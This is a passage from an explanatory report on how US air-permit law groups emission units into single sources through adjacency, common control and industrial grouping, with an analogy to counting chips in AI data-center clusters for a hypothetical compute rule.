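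Judge Silberman agreed with the outcome but thought EPA could have avoided the dispute. The Act lets the head of EPA publish a finding that a local decision rests on a determination of "nationwide scope or effect", which sends any challenge to the D.C. Circuit. In his view, the functional reading that EPA applied to Summit's wells plainly qualified. If EPA had published the finding, that court would probably have settled the meaning of "adjacent" for the whole country.

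EPA was now free to keep the functional reading outside the Sixth Circuit, but three months later it released draft guidance that abandoned it. It had already replaced that reading for oil and gas, the industry that had caused most of the trouble.

### The quarter-mile rule for oil and gas

EPA proposed a definition of "adjacent" for oil and gas in September 2015, received more than 19,000 comments, and published the final version in June 2016 as EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016). The rule leaves the requirement of common control as it was. Its new wording has four elements:

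- Industry: the definition covers onshore activities in major group 13 of the industrial code, oil and gas extraction. That includes drilling, wells and processing in the field. Long-distance gas transmission and local distribution belong to group 49, so the definition does not apply to them.
- Surface site: units on the same surface site are adjacent without any further test. A surface site is the graded pad, gravel pad, foundation or platform on which the equipment stands, or the immediate spot to which someone has fixed it.
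- Distance: units on different surface sites can be adjacent only if the sites lie within a quarter mile (1,320 feet) of each other. The regulator measures from the center of the equipment, not from the property line.
- Shared equipment: sites within that distance are adjacent only if they also share equipment. The examples in the rule are storage tanks for produced fluids, separators, gas dehydrators and emissions control devices.

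An operator planning a new well should therefore check what other equipment it has within a quarter mile. If it already has a tank in that area and will store the new well's output there, it must add the tank's emissions to the well's. EPA explained in the preamble that two wells do not share equipment merely because they feed the same pipeline. This removes the difficulty that pipelines had caused for the functional reading.

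The definition would probably have made Summit's field a smaller source than EPA found, though still a major one. Adding the nearest well, 500 feet from the plant, would have been enough to pass the threshold, while wells and flares more than a quarter mile away would have been excluded.

EPA had not planned to require shared equipment. It had proposed two versions of the rule. Option 1, which it preferred, would have counted everything within a quarter mile as adjacent. Option 2 would also have counted more distant sites if they had what EPA called "exclusive functional interrelatedness". EPA thought Option 1 copied the practice of several oil-producing states, but commenters said it had misread them. Those states treated the quarter mile as an outer limit and still decided case by case which equipment within it made up one plant. EPA then took the same approach, replacing functional interrelatedness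 with the more precise test of shared equipment.

The 2016 rule therefore uses function in the opposite way from most of EPA's earlier letters. It treats nearby sites as separate if they have no functional link, and it keeps distant sites separate however closely they work together.

Some commenters argued that EPA could not do any of this because "adjacent" means touching, or because *Summit* had fixed its meaning. EPA answered that the *Summit* court had reviewed an interpretation of an undefined word, while the agency was now defining the word through rulemaking. An agency that defines a term by regulation may depart from the dictionary. This fits the *Summit* opinion, which had left rulemaking open to EPA.

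### Why a quarter mile

Commenters proposed limits ranging from 44 feet to one mile. One took the 44-foot figure from federal land-management guidance, and another described a mile as the size of the largest manufacturing plant that counts as one source. Several proposed a city block but disagreed about its length. Others preferred a distance based on the size of the operator's lease.

EPA kept the quarter mile because oil states already used it in their permitting guidance, operations within that distance were likely to be connected, and it matched the usual spacing of wells. A square 40-acre lease has sides of a quarter mile, or 1,320 feet. EPA rejected limits that varied with the lease because they would have complicated permitting.

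All three reasons concern how the oil industry operates rather than how pollution spreads. Several states did raise air quality when they argued for measuring from the property boundary, which they considered the most relevant distance. Companies answered that oil sites often have no fence and that anyone can find the equipment by GPS, and EPA sided with them. The limit is also awkward because wells at the centers of neighboring 40-acre squares are exactly a quarter mile apart, so moving one by a few feet can put it inside or outside the limit.

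One commenter predicted that companies would spread their equipment over more land to stay outside the limit, at the expense of landowners and communities. Another argued that major-source permits would bring substantial health benefits, since state rules for minor sources vary widely. Some states feared having to repeat their determinations every time a well changed owners. All the oil and gas companies that commented opposed Option 2 as unpredictable.

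EPA doubted that companies would move wells to avoid a permit. It expected well locations to depend more on where the oil is, state spacing rules, the landowner's conditions and drilling methods that put many wells on one pad. It also saw little environmental benefit in larger groupings, because federal standards already limited emissions from most new equipment at sources of any size. When a commenter objected that those standards didn't cover older equipment, EPA pointed out that major-source construction permits also impose new controls only on new or modified equipment. That answers the objection about older equipment, but it doesn't address cases where the federal standards are less strict than a major-source permit would be.

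The definition is mandatory only where EPA issues the permits or has delegated that authority to a state. States with their own approved programs may choose whether to adopt it. Some local agencies in California have long treated oil operations on contiguous leases as single sources, and they can continue to do so.

### Chains of sites

A distance limit raises the question of whether two sites too far apart to be adjacent can still be grouped through a third site near both. If site A is within a quarter mile of B, and B is within a quarter mile of C, A and C may be nearly half a mile apart. If such chains counted, 100 sites in a line at quarter-mile intervals would form a single source almost 25 miles long.

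EPA called this "daisy chaining" and asked for comments on it. Most commenters opposed it, some because a single source could then extend for dozens of miles. EPA agreed with the opponents because chained sources could cross from one permitting agency's territory into another's, would not resemble a plant in any ordinary sense, and would add work without improving air quality.

The preamble illustrates the point with four sites under one owner:

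| Site | Distance | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Existing site | Tanks, a pump, a heater and a flare | The starting source |
| B | Within a quarter mile of A | Sends its water to A's tanks | One source with A |
| C | Within a quarter mile of B, but farther from A | Shares nothing with B | Separate, even if it sends material to A's tanks |
| D | Within a quarter mile of A, but farther from B and C | Sends its water to A's tanks | One source with A and B |

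Site A is the hub because it has the shared equipment, and B and D are spokes. B and D belong to the same source although they are more than a quarter mile apart, because EPA measures from the hub. A site that is near a spoke but not the hub is not part of that source.

EPA did not work through the harder case, in which B has its own separator that C uses. B and C would then meet the definition, because they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment. A and B also meet it, but A and C do not. The regulator could count all three sites as one source and accept a short chain, or group B with only A or only C. EPA's stated policy suggests not counting all three together, but it doesn't settle which pair to keep. EPA conceded that it could not eliminate case-by-case decisions. In August 2017 its Denver office issued one on how "surface site" and "shared equipment" applied to a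 dehydrator site, and EPA lists that decision in its index of determinations.

### The 2019 guidance for all other industries

For every industry outside group 13, EPA requires adjacent properties to be physically near each other but sets no maximum distance. Its guidance of November 26, 2019, signed by Idsal, treats properties that don't touch as adjacent only if they are "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring". Under the guidance, a functional relationship no longer makes properties adjacent if they are not close to each other.

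EPA will not separate neighboring sites just because they lack a functional relationship. The two gasoline terminals that it separated in 1999 were 0.9 miles apart, and the only question about their location now would be whether that is near. EPA considered adding a test, such as whether sites share equipment, to prevent excessive grouping, but decided against it. Oil sites often lie close together without any operational tie, but EPA judged this unlikely in most other industries, without giving figures.

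Roads and railways come under an allowance for "some limited separation by, for example, a right of way", meaning a strip of land that others may use for passage. Idsal did not name roads or railways, set a maximum width, or explain what other "similar intervening property" might qualify. A factory on both sides of a street would almost certainly count as one source, but the case of a factory on both sides of a wide rail yard could be argued either way. Idsal also called her approach generally consistent with Wehrum's withdrawn 2007 memo, under which sites separated by a highway or a city block could count as close.

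EPA again declined to set a fixed distance, and Idsal added that the appropriate distance may vary with "the nature of the industry involved". This leaves officials some of the flexibility that the guidance otherwise removes. EPA had told the *Summit* court that distance means little without context, and an official who considers how far apart the parts of a steel mill usually are will soon also consider how those parts work together.

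Agencies that issue permits under delegated federal authority are expected to follow the guidance. States with their own approved programs may keep the functional reading. Idsal rejected commenters' suggestions that this older reading had been unlawful outside the Sixth Circuit, and she recommended applying the new reading only to future determinations. She also discouraged agencies from splitting up a source solely because EPA had changed its view, if the owner had already used its single-source status to offset emissions.

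The guidance was still in effect in early October 2026. EPA's web page for data-center developers, updated on October 1, lists it under aggregation and adjacency. The index of determinations, updated in March 2026, labels the 2007 memo "withdrawn" and the 2012 memo "vacated" but puts no such label on the 2019 guidance, and the guidance's own web page, *"Adjacent" Guidance*, has no withdrawal notice. The lawyers Nasi and Wussow also described it as in effect in January 2026. It has remained in place through two changes of administration, but because it is guidance, a future head of the air office could withdraw it by memo, as McCarthy withdrew Wehrum's.

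### Fixed distance or case-by-case judgment

The readings differ most at the extremes. The table applies each reading to pairs of sites with the same owner and industrial group, assuming for comparison that the oil and gas definition covered them all.

| The two sites | EPA's functional letters | 2016 oil and gas rule | 2019 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet apart across a road, with nothing in common | Probably separate | Separate | Almost certainly one source |
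| 1,000 feet apart, with a shared storage tank | One source | One source | Probably one source |
| Half a mile apart, with a shared storage tank | Probably one source | Separate | Uncertain |
| 20 miles apart, with a channel carrying raw material between them | One source, as at the Great Salt Lake | Separate | Separate |

Only the 2016 rule gives a definite answer in every row. The 2019 guidance is clear at 300 feet and 20 miles but unclear at half a mile, where a company might well want to build.

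A lawsuit in Pennsylvania left the question of adjacency unsettled for more than three years. Ultra Resources, a gas producer, ran eight compressor stations in two counties, each under a separate state authorization (Babst Calland, *Pennsylvania Natural Gas Operator Prevails in Air Aggregation Case*). Counted together, they would have exceeded the threshold for a major source (Fulbright Fracking Blog, *Middle District of Pennsylvania finds separate natural gas compressor stations*, 2015). An environmental group, Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future, sued Ultra in July 2011 for building a major source of nitrogen oxides without the right permit. In September 2012 the judge refused to dismiss the suit (MGKF Litigation Blog, 2012). In February 2015 he ruled for Ultra, agreeing with the state agency that the stations were not on adjacent properties.

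The parties had spent more than three and a half years on the status of eight stations, and the ruling did little to clarify how to decide later cases. According to the National Law Review, the judge's analysis left room to argue that agencies outside the Sixth Circuit should still consider, case by case, whether facilities are functionally interrelated. LexBlog described the decision as "further muddying the waters". With a quarter-mile limit, the state would have begun by measuring the 28 distances between pairs of stations. If all of them exceeded 1,320 feet, those measurements would have settled that the stations were not adjacent.

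Litigated cases make case-by-case judgment look more burdensome than it is, because the easy determinations never reach a court. Commenters on the oil and gas rule cited two EPA attempts to assess functional links that took years, went to court and ended with no sources grouped. They had no count of the determinations that were settled by letter within a month. A fixed limit also has drawbacks. EPA needed a rulemaking to set one, and an agency might need to repeat that process for each industry, because a limit based on the spacing of oil wells would make no sense for shipyards.

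A fixed distance is also easier to evade, because an operator who knows the limit is 1,320 feet can build at 1,400. Under the 2016 rule, an operator can also keep two neighboring sites from being counted as one by buying another storage tank so that they share no equipment. A tank may cost far less than a major-source permit. Under case-by-case judgment, the operator can't be sure what distance is enough, and has to leave a wider margin or risk a suit like the one against Ultra. That uncertainty deters evasion, but it also burdens companies that never intended to evade the rules.

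EPA's answer to the evasion problem depended on the fact that the resource and the landowner largely determine where oil and gas sites go. That answer is much weaker for an industry that can choose its locations freely. A fixed limit for such an industry needs a second test that is expensive to get around, or a clause that lets the regulator disregard a layout whose only purpose is to avoid the threshold.

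### Who settles the meaning now

*Summit* turned partly on whether the court had to defer to EPA's reading. The Supreme Court has since narrowed deference to agencies twice.

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned an agency's reading of its own regulations, the kind of reading at issue in *Summit*. The Court kept the rule of *Auer v. Robbins* but attached conditions. Before deferring to the agency, a judge must use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment instead of a convenient argument for a lawsuit.

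EPA's functional reading would have had trouble meeting these conditions. It came largely from letters that regional officials wrote about individual plants, and the 1980 preamble counted against it. The 2019 guidance carries the authority of the head of the air office, but it reversed a practice of several decades, and courts under *Kisor* rarely defer to a new reading that conflicts with an old one. A judge today would probably decide independently that "adjacent" means near. Any deference to EPA would be on how near is near enough, the point on which Judge Moore had thought the word ambiguous.

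*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which concerned statutes, overruled *Chevron*, so judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. They must find the best reading themselves, though the agency's view may persuade them. Congress can still give an agency discretion to define a term, within limits that the courts enforce.

The end of *Chevron* deference affects the quarter-mile rule more than the 2019 guidance, because EPA defended the rule by citing *Chevron* and the ambiguity of "stationary source" in the Act. The rule is still fairly safe. The deadline for challenging it directly passed in August 2016, and the justices stated in *Loper Bright* that earlier holdings under *Chevron* remain binding as precedent, including the one on stationary sources. The 2018 ruling on regional consistency, in which Edwards deferred to EPA, has the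 same protection. A new definition of "adjacent" would lack that protection, so EPA would have to persuade a court that the definition fits the best reading of "building, structure, facility, or installation", or that Congress left the choice to the agency. If a legislature now used "adjacent" in a statute without defining it, judges would decide what it means, unless the statute expressly gave a regulator the power to define it.

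## Common control: who must be running the units

Two sites that touch and share an industrial code can still count as separate sources because different people run them. The common-control requirement asks whether one person, which can be a company, controls all the units, directly or through other companies. This is easy to settle when one company owns and operates everything, but disputes arise when several companies divide the ownership, operation and benefit, as they often do at large AI data centers.

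Neither the Clean Air Act nor EPA's regulations define control. Roughly, one company controls another when it can decide what the other does. Ownership usually brings that power, though an owner can let another company run its plant. A contract may too, for example if it lets a factory order its neighbor to shut down a boiler, but most contracts only oblige the parties to trade on agreed terms. Commercial dependence doesn't necessarily bring control. A bakery that sells all its bread to one supermarket may have to close if the supermarket stops buying, but the supermarket can't tell it when to replace its ovens. Since 1980 EPA has changed its view of how much contracts and dependence matter.

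### Securities law and the TEX-USS plant

EPA first looked for a simple numerical test of control, such as a fixed share of a company's votes, and asked for comments, but found no version convincing. Its rule of September 11, 1980, quoted in *National Fuel Gas Midstream Corp. and NFG Midstream Trout Run, LLC* (Cohn Jubelirer, 2017), described control as a difficult question of fact that involved one company's power "to affect the construction decisions or pollution control decisions" of another. EPA would decide it case by case, guided by the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition. Under that definition, one company controls another if it can "direct or cause the direction of" the other's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other arrangement.

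EPA's enforcement staff had already used the securities definition two months earlier. Texaco and U.S. Steel were planning a polyethylene plant, to be owned by their partnership, TEX-USS, on a site adjoining a plant that belonged to a wholly owned subsidiary of U.S. Steel. Edward Reich, who had also decided the Shell refinery case, noted in EPA's July memo *PSD Applicability* (1980) that the partners had an equal say and that U.S. Steel could veto anything Texaco proposed. He concluded that U.S. Steel could "cause the direction of the management" of the partnership and so controlled both plants. The new plant was therefore a major modification of an existing source, not a new source.

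Reich's reasoning stretches the definition a little, because an equal partner can block a plan but can't impose one. Texaco had the same veto, so by the same logic it controlled the plant too. If Texaco had owned a refinery next door, the polyethylene plant would have belonged with both the refinery and U.S. Steel's plant, and a regulator would have had to decide whether the joint venture made two unrelated companies' plants one source. Reich didn't need to answer that question. Partnerships have come up again in the San Antonio dispute over a data center and its power plant.

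### The presumption about companies on another's land

Companies often build on somebody else's industrial site, and the securities definition is little help to officials in these cases. On September 18, 1995, William Spratlin, who ran the air division at EPA's regional office in Kansas City, wrote to Iowa's air bureau about how to handle them. Companies, he wrote, "don't just locate on another's property and do whatever they want". A lease or contract normally governs their dealings with the landowner. His office therefore presumed that the newcomer and the landowner had a control relationship, and left it to them to show otherwise.

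To overcome the presumption, the companies had to say whether they shared workers, plant managers, security guards, executives, equipment or pollution controls, and whether the managers of one could make decisions about pollution at the other. Spratlin also asked about payroll and health plans, whether the newcomer could buy and sell elsewhere, who accepted responsibility for violations, and what would happen to one company if the other shut down. Either common management or common payroll would probably be enough to show control. Without such a major indicator, "a significant number" of lesser ties could be enough, though he didn't say how many.

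The letter also discusses evasion openly. Spratlin's office had found at least one company that set up an "unrelated" corporation in the middle of its own property so that the land on either side would look like separate sites. The company's president also controlled that corporation, and EPA refused to recognize the split. Spratlin also warned that companies could use short-term contracts to stay separate long enough to avoid a major-source permit, then merge to take advantage of netting, in which emission cuts in one part of a source offset increases in another. He suggested a permit condition requiring companies to report a merger, and an investigation if they merged within, say, two years.

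A presumption suits this problem because the companies have the contracts and the regulator does not. Spratlin told Iowa that a permitting agency could treat an application as incomplete if the applicant refused to hand over the documents. But he also used Webster's definition of control, which includes "to exercise restraining or directing influence over", and almost every large customer has some influence over its supplier.

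EPA's 1996 guidance on military bases went further, counting the power to influence a facility's production levels as control. Some later determinations found common control only because one company could affect how much the other produced. Much of the difficulty involved landfills, which have to control the gas that rotting waste gives off. Another company often wants that gas as fuel and builds a plant next door. About ten of the entries in EPA's index of determinations concern whether a landfill and the operations that collect, process or burn its gas are under common control. In 2009, for instance, EPA found common control between Ocean County Landfill in New Jersey and the gas-to-energy plant beside it.

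### The Meadowbrook letter

Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant that would turn gas from Keystone Sanitary Landfill, in Pennsylvania, into pipeline-quality natural gas. According to Meadowbrook, the two properties would touch and the operations would belong to the same industrial group, so common control was the only part of the test still in doubt. The companies had no common ownership. Keystone would own the pipe carrying the gas up to an agreed point, and Meadowbrook would own the rest.

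Keystone would normally meet its federal duty to control landfill gas by sending it to Meadowbrook, but it kept enough flares to burn all of the gas if Meadowbrook stopped taking it. Meadowbrook had the right to buy all the gas the landfill produced but was required to accept only as much as it could process. It had spare capacity and was looking for other suppliers.

William Wehrum, back at EPA as head of the air office, admitted in his letter of April 30, 2018, that the agency's older approach could support either answer. An official could group Keystone and Meadowbrook because Keystone relied on Meadowbrook to dispose of its gas and could affect how much Meadowbrook produced, or separate them because each could operate without the other and they shared no staff, managers or equipment. EPA (2018) took this ambiguity as a reason to narrow its reading.

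Under the new reading, control means the power to dictate the outcome of another company's decisions. Influence, however strong, is not enough if the other company can still choose a different course. EPA also considers only decisions that can affect whether an air-permit requirement applies to the other company or whether that company complies with one. These include decisions about building equipment that emits pollution, running it, installing pollution controls and monitoring emissions. Having one company provide the guards for both sites no longer counts, though it was on Spratlin's list.

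In an example from EPA, a contract requires company A to accept and process all of a raw material that company B makes. B's output then affects A's production and probably A's emissions, but B does not control A if A decides for itself how to run its equipment and whether to expand. EPA added that officials should consider dependence under the industrial-grouping part of the test, where they ask whether one unit is a support facility for another.

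The main argument for the change was that one company would be responsible for equipment it could not check. A company official must certify a Title V permit application and the source's compliance, and Meadowbrook pointed out that a false certification could bring criminal liability. Keystone's official would have had to certify without access to Meadowbrook's proprietary equipment. Construction permits raise a similar problem, since an operator must account for five years of emission changes across the whole source.

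This is a serious difficulty about which company is responsible for which units, but a regulator could in principle add the two companies' emissions together and still hold each responsible only for its own units. That would leave another problem, because extra emissions from Keystone would use up room under the threshold that Meadowbrook might need, and Meadowbrook could do nothing about it. EPA thought that sort of result inequitable, though someone living next to both sites might care more about the total emissions.

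EPA stated that nobody should use the new reading to split a source artificially, but it did not restore the presumption that would help a regulator detect a split. The letter doesn't bind states with their own approved programs, so Pennsylvania kept the final decision on Meadowbrook. Six months later, EPA (2018) restated the test in a letter about a Wisconsin landfill and the energy company Ameresco. The two already had separate operating permits.

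### One landfill under three tests

The first row of the table is the real Meadowbrook case. The other rows change one fact at a time to show where the tests differ, and their answers are inferences from how EPA described each test.

| Arrangement | Securities definition, 1980 | List of ties, 1995 | Power to dictate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant takes the landfill's gas, and the landfill has its own flares | No control | Could go either way | No control |
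| The plant stands on land leased from the landfill | No control, unless the lease gives power over management | Control presumed | No control, unless the lease lets the landfill dictate decisions about emissions |
| The landfill has no flares | Probably no control | Probably control | Probably control |
| A contract lets the landfill decide how the plant runs its pollution equipment | Unclear | Probably control | Control |

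The 2018 test is narrower than the 1995 list, but it isn't always the most lenient. Without flares, the landfill would break the law whenever the plant refused its gas, so the plant could dictate whether the landfill complied. In reaching its conclusion about Meadowbrook, EPA assumed that no change to Keystone's permit would give Meadowbrook such power. In the last row, the securities definition is hard to apply because the landfill has no general say over the plant's management, yet the landfill decides the one thing that air law regulates.

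### Sister companies under one parent

Spratlin thought it obvious that common ownership amounts to common control. A Pennsylvania case shows how a company that owns its sites through subsidiaries can contest that.

National Fuel Gas Company, a holding company, owned all of Seneca Resources, which drilled for gas. Through another subsidiary, it also owned all of Trout Run, which processed the gas. In 2013 Trout Run applied for a permit for its Bodine compressor station. The state's environmental department counted the station and a nearby Seneca well pad as one source, even though the well pad was exempt from permits. The department eventually based its finding of common control on the parent's 100 percent ownership of both companies, the executives they shared, and operations so integrated that the companies looked like sections of one organization.

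The state's Environmental Hearing Board, which hears appeals against the department, agreed that the sites were one source but gave a different reason. It did not think ownership was enough to establish common control, and it used the Oxford dictionary's definition, under which control includes the power to influence. It found that the parent had the "power of the purse". The same man was chief executive of the parent and chairman of both Seneca and the company above Trout Run, and he and the treasurer reviewed the subsidiaries' budgets and decided which projects got capital. The two sites shared no workforce, plant managers, equipment or environmental compliance staff, and employees of one company needed permission to enter the other's site.

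In June 2017 the Commonwealth Court rejected both approaches. Cohn Jubelirer wrote that control requires the power to direct, so influence was too lax a standard. Ownership alone was not enough either, because the law treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, even if it has only one. She relied on *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court refused to make a parent company pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's hazardous waste merely because the two shared directors. In this case, where one of the sites was exempt, the department had to prove that the parent was directly involved in operations at both sites, or that the companies were so entangled that a court could disregard their separate status. The court vacated the board's decision and sent the case back without ruling that the sites were separate sources. In December 2017 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania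 declined the department's appeal in *Seneca Resources Corp v. PA DEP (petitions for allowance of appeal)* (2017), which left the ruling in place.

The court's best reason concerned enforcement. Bernard Labuskes, a judge on the board, had already complained that the department put both sites into one bubble to add up their emissions and then "popped that bubble" when it wrote the permit. Seneca's emissions limited what Trout Run could do, even though Trout Run had no power to give Seneca orders.

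The ruling is weak because National Fuel, the parent, decided whether to pay for new compressors and wells, and EPA's 1980 description of control included construction decisions. The board had also pointed out that control is a power a company has whether or not it uses it. By demanding proof of involvement in operations, the court came close to requiring that the power be used. *Bestfoods* was about who should pay for past pollution, while a single-source determination settles whose emissions to add together, and it's not clear that the same standard should govern both. Under the court's standard, a company could avoid having neighboring plants counted as one source by putting them into separate subsidiaries, giving each its own staff, and keeping head office out of daily operations.

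Federal practice is closer to the board's result. Reich treated the U.S. Steel subsidiary's plant as under U.S. Steel's control without further proof, and the Meadowbrook letter lists parent-subsidiary relationships among the ways one company can hold the power to dictate. For EPA's accident-prevention program, *What does "control of the same person" mean?* interprets the phrase as "corporate control, not site management", so two separately managed divisions of one corporation count together. But a division isn't a separate legal person, so this doesn't settle whether sister companies count together. The Pennsylvania decision is also unreported, which limits its weight as precedent.

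### Who controls an AI cluster

An AI data center may involve as many as four firms. A landlord owns the land and buildings, another firm owns the chips, a cloud operator maintains them and sells access, and a model developer decides what they compute. One firm often fills several of these roles.

At Stargate New Mexico, a campus under construction in Santa Teresa, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, projects that the campus will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. In a letter supporting the air permits for the site's behind-the-meter power plants, Oracle (2026) calls itself the campus's "tenant," so another firm is the landlord. Oracle also promised to pay all of the site's energy costs. Suppose a compute rule borrowed the common-control requirement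 and the companies had an ordinary cloud arrangement, in which Oracle runs the machines and OpenAI chooses the work.

Under the securities definition, Oracle controls the cluster. Oracle runs the chips itself, OpenAI is a very large customer, and neither company directs the other's management. The answer could change if OpenAI had a contractual veto over how Oracle ran the site, because Reich treated a veto as control.

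Spratlin's approach would probably treat Oracle, its landlord and OpenAI as under common control. Oracle is on another company's land, so the presumption of common control covers it and the landlord. An official would then ask whether Oracle could sell the capacity to somebody else and what OpenAI would do if the campus shut down. Oracle and OpenAI probably depend on each other, since the whole site has one user. The presumption would work badly for compute, though, because if a landlord leased neighboring plots to two rival clouds, it would link them even though neither could run anything on the other's chips.

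Under the 2018 test, the controller depends on the duty, because EPA asked who can dictate the decisions that the law regulates. Oracle would be the controller under a compute rule that requires reporting the number of installed chips or protecting them from theft, while OpenAI would be the controller under one that requires reporting a training run or testing the resulting model. The same chips can therefore have two controllers. Oracle's promise to pay for the energy would not make it the controller of the power plant, since paying for energy is not the same as dictating how the plant runs.

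### Control over the hardware or over the workload

The difference is clearest when one developer rents from several clouds. This example uses the earlier hypothetical threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that the location and industry requirements are met.

| Arrangement | Counting by who controls the hardware | Counting by who controls the workload |
|---|---|---|
| One developer rents 4,000 from each of three clouds | Three clusters of 4,000, none covered | One cluster of 12,000, covered |
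| One cloud rents 4,000 to each of three developers | One cluster of 12,000, covered | Three clusters of 4,000, none covered |

The three clouds in the first row don't comfortably count as one under any of EPA's tests, because they are unrelated companies and the developer doesn't run any of them. Under the reasoning of the Meadowbrook letter, even a developer that took all of a cloud's capacity would not control that cloud as long as the cloud company decided how to run its own equipment. A rule meant to cover this arrangement therefore has to depend on the computation rather than on who controls the companies.

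Counting by workload makes sense if the concern is that one developer could train a very capable model, because the relevant quantity is then the number of chips the developer can use together, whoever owns them. The three cloud operators may not know about one another, so only the developer can add up the total. EPA's point about certification also supports counting by workload, since a cloud operator may be unable to say what its customer is training and would be certifying somebody else's conduct. If a quota counted chips by control alone, without any location requirement, the choice of whether to count by workload would decide almost every hard case.

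Workloads can change within hours. A developer could rent 9,000 chips during its reporting week and 12,000 the next, or divide its rentals among subsidiaries. The rule would need a counting period, and it would have to treat a parent's power over its subsidiaries as control even when the parent doesn't use it, which the Pennsylvania court would not do. Regulators would also need to see rental contracts, which are private.

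Hardware is much easier to find. Epoch AI's estimates for Santa Teresa rest on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, and a building with 1,750 megawatts of computing equipment is hard to hide or move. The owner or operator of the chips can also cut off a customer, limit how many chips it gets, and keep records. Counting by hardware resembles air law's use of potential to emit, since the regulator doesn't have to track what the chips do each day. A cloud provider could accept an enforceable cap on how many chips any one customer may use together, as a plant accepts a cap on its operating hours.

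The hardware reading covers clouds whose customers never use more than a few hundred chips each, but it misses a developer that uses three suppliers. It also gives companies a reason to put each data center into a separate subsidiary. A rule could count chips together if one firm controls either the hardware or the workload, and give each firm only the duties it can perform. Some chips would then count twice, once toward the cloud's total and once toward the developer's. Double counting does no harm in a reporting rule, but under a quota, regulators would have to decide whose allowance the chips use up.

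## The same industrial grouping: what the activity is for

Two neighboring units under the same control still count as separate sources if they belong to different industries. Officials decide this by comparing the first two digits of the four-digit codes that the SIC catalog gives every kind of business. A brewery, for example, has the code 2082 (malt beverages), which puts it in major group 20 (food and kindred products).

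The major groups are broad. Manufacturing, from bread to aircraft, is divided into twenty of them, according to EPA's *Statistical Methodology for Assigning Emissions to Industries in the United States* (2001). A company with a brewery and a sausage factory on one site would have a single source, because both belong to the food group. If it had a paper mill (group 26) instead of the sausage factory, it would have two sources.

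EPA had chosen the industrial classification code as an easy stand-in for function. In 1990, a House committee gave another reason for using it, which was to prevent "dissimilar sources, like a power plant and an adjacent coal mine" from counting as one merely because they had the same owner. The passage appears in *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), a D.C. Circuit ruling on hazardous pollutants.

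Statisticians designed the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) to describe the economy, and regulators adopted it later. According to *Statistical Policy*, an archived US government document, a business's code can affect its federal benefits, its taxes and its liability under health and other regulations, so a business has a reason to prefer one code to another. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Single Source Determination Guidance* (2017) accepts "any superseding SIC manual" as well as the 1972 edition, but the last edition came out in 1987, before cloud computing or cryptocurrency existed.

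### Support facilities

A large plant usually contains units that would have different industrial codes if they stood alone. Bumpers and Williams, in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on EPA Oil and Gas Source Aggregation* (2013), explain that a source takes its code from its primary activity, which depends on its principal product. An official therefore first identifies the site's main product. Units in the same major group as the primary activity meet the requirement. The official treats any other unit as part of the primary activity if it is a support facility, which North Carolina DEQ describes as one that "conveys, stores, or otherwise assists in the production of" the primary product.

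Suppose a brewery controls a power plant, a bottle works and a restaurant on its land. On their own, these would fall in industrial groups 49, 32 and 58. The power plant supplies steam and electricity for brewing, so it takes the brewery's code. The restaurant sells the beer but doesn't help make it, so it stays separate. The bottle works is harder to classify because bottling is part of producing beer for sale, but the works might also sell bottles to other companies.

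A unit with several customers belongs with the one it mainly serves, but "mainly" can be ambiguous. If the power plant sends 70 percent of its steam to the brewery and 30 percent to a greenhouse, it clearly belongs with the brewery. If it splits its steam 40, 35 and 25 percent among three neighbors, it might belong with the largest customer or, if "mainly" means more than half, with none of them. North Carolina's definition contains no percentage. The shares may also change from year to year, but the owner needs a stable answer before building.

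Sixteen of the 56 entries in EPA's index of determinations involve the industrial grouping, and fifteen of those also mention a support relationship. EPA considered whether a power plant and a Coors brewery were a single source in 1998, and whether six generating units and an Oscar Mayer food plant were in 1999. Sierra Club and Public Citizen make the same kind of single-source claim about the power plants at two data center campuses in San Antonio.

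### Function in all three parts of the test

The support-facility doctrine brought function back into a test from which EPA had tried to exclude it. Taken literally, it even reverses the result in the House committee's example of a power plant and the coal mine next door. The industrial codes alone keep the two separate, but a mine that sends all its coal to the plant surely "assists in the production" of electricity. If the mine counts as a support facility, it takes the plant's code, and one company's mine and plant become a single source.

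An official could avoid this result by deciding that supplying raw material doesn't count as support. But at the Great Salt Lake, EPA found a "support relationship" between the minerals plant and the distant pump station that supplied it, as Suhrheinrich noted in *Summit Petroleum*.

The General Motors case of 1981 helps explain why officials began to consider function under "adjacent" as well. The two plants were a mile apart. Both made cars, and according to an EPA summary, they met the industrial and control criteria "without argument". Under the industrial criterion, a support relationship can only overcome a difference in codes, so EPA had to count the link between the plants under "adjacent" instead.

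EPA also considered function when it judged common control. In the 1998 Coors letter, its Denver office listed a "support/dependency relationship" as one way for companies without common ownership to be under common control, Bumpers and Williams report. The fact that one unit served another could then help satisfy all three requirements. In principle, a power plant some miles from a factory, in a different industry and with a different owner, could become part of the factory's source mostly because it supplied the factory. EPA had meant the three requirements to limit one another, which they can't do if the same evidence proves all of them.

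North Carolina DEQ avoids this problem by treating the three criteria as "distinct and independent" and using the support-facility concept only for the industrial code. The 2018 Meadowbrook letter and the 2019 guidance on "adjacent" have since moved federal policy in the same direction. Under these policies, a support relationship can join two units with different codes only if they are already near each other and under common control.

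### Hazardous pollutants

The program for hazardous air pollutants does not require operations to share an industrial grouping to count as one source. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act defines a major source as a stationary source, or a group of them, "located within a contiguous area and under common control" whose potential emissions reach the program's thresholds. Suppose a company makes paint (group 28) and boats (group 37) on one site, and each operation could emit 6 tons of the same solvent. The site is one source with potential emissions of 12 tons, above the 10-ton threshold for a single pollutant, so both operations must meet the stricter standards. If regulators divided the site by industry, each operation would be a separate source below the threshold.

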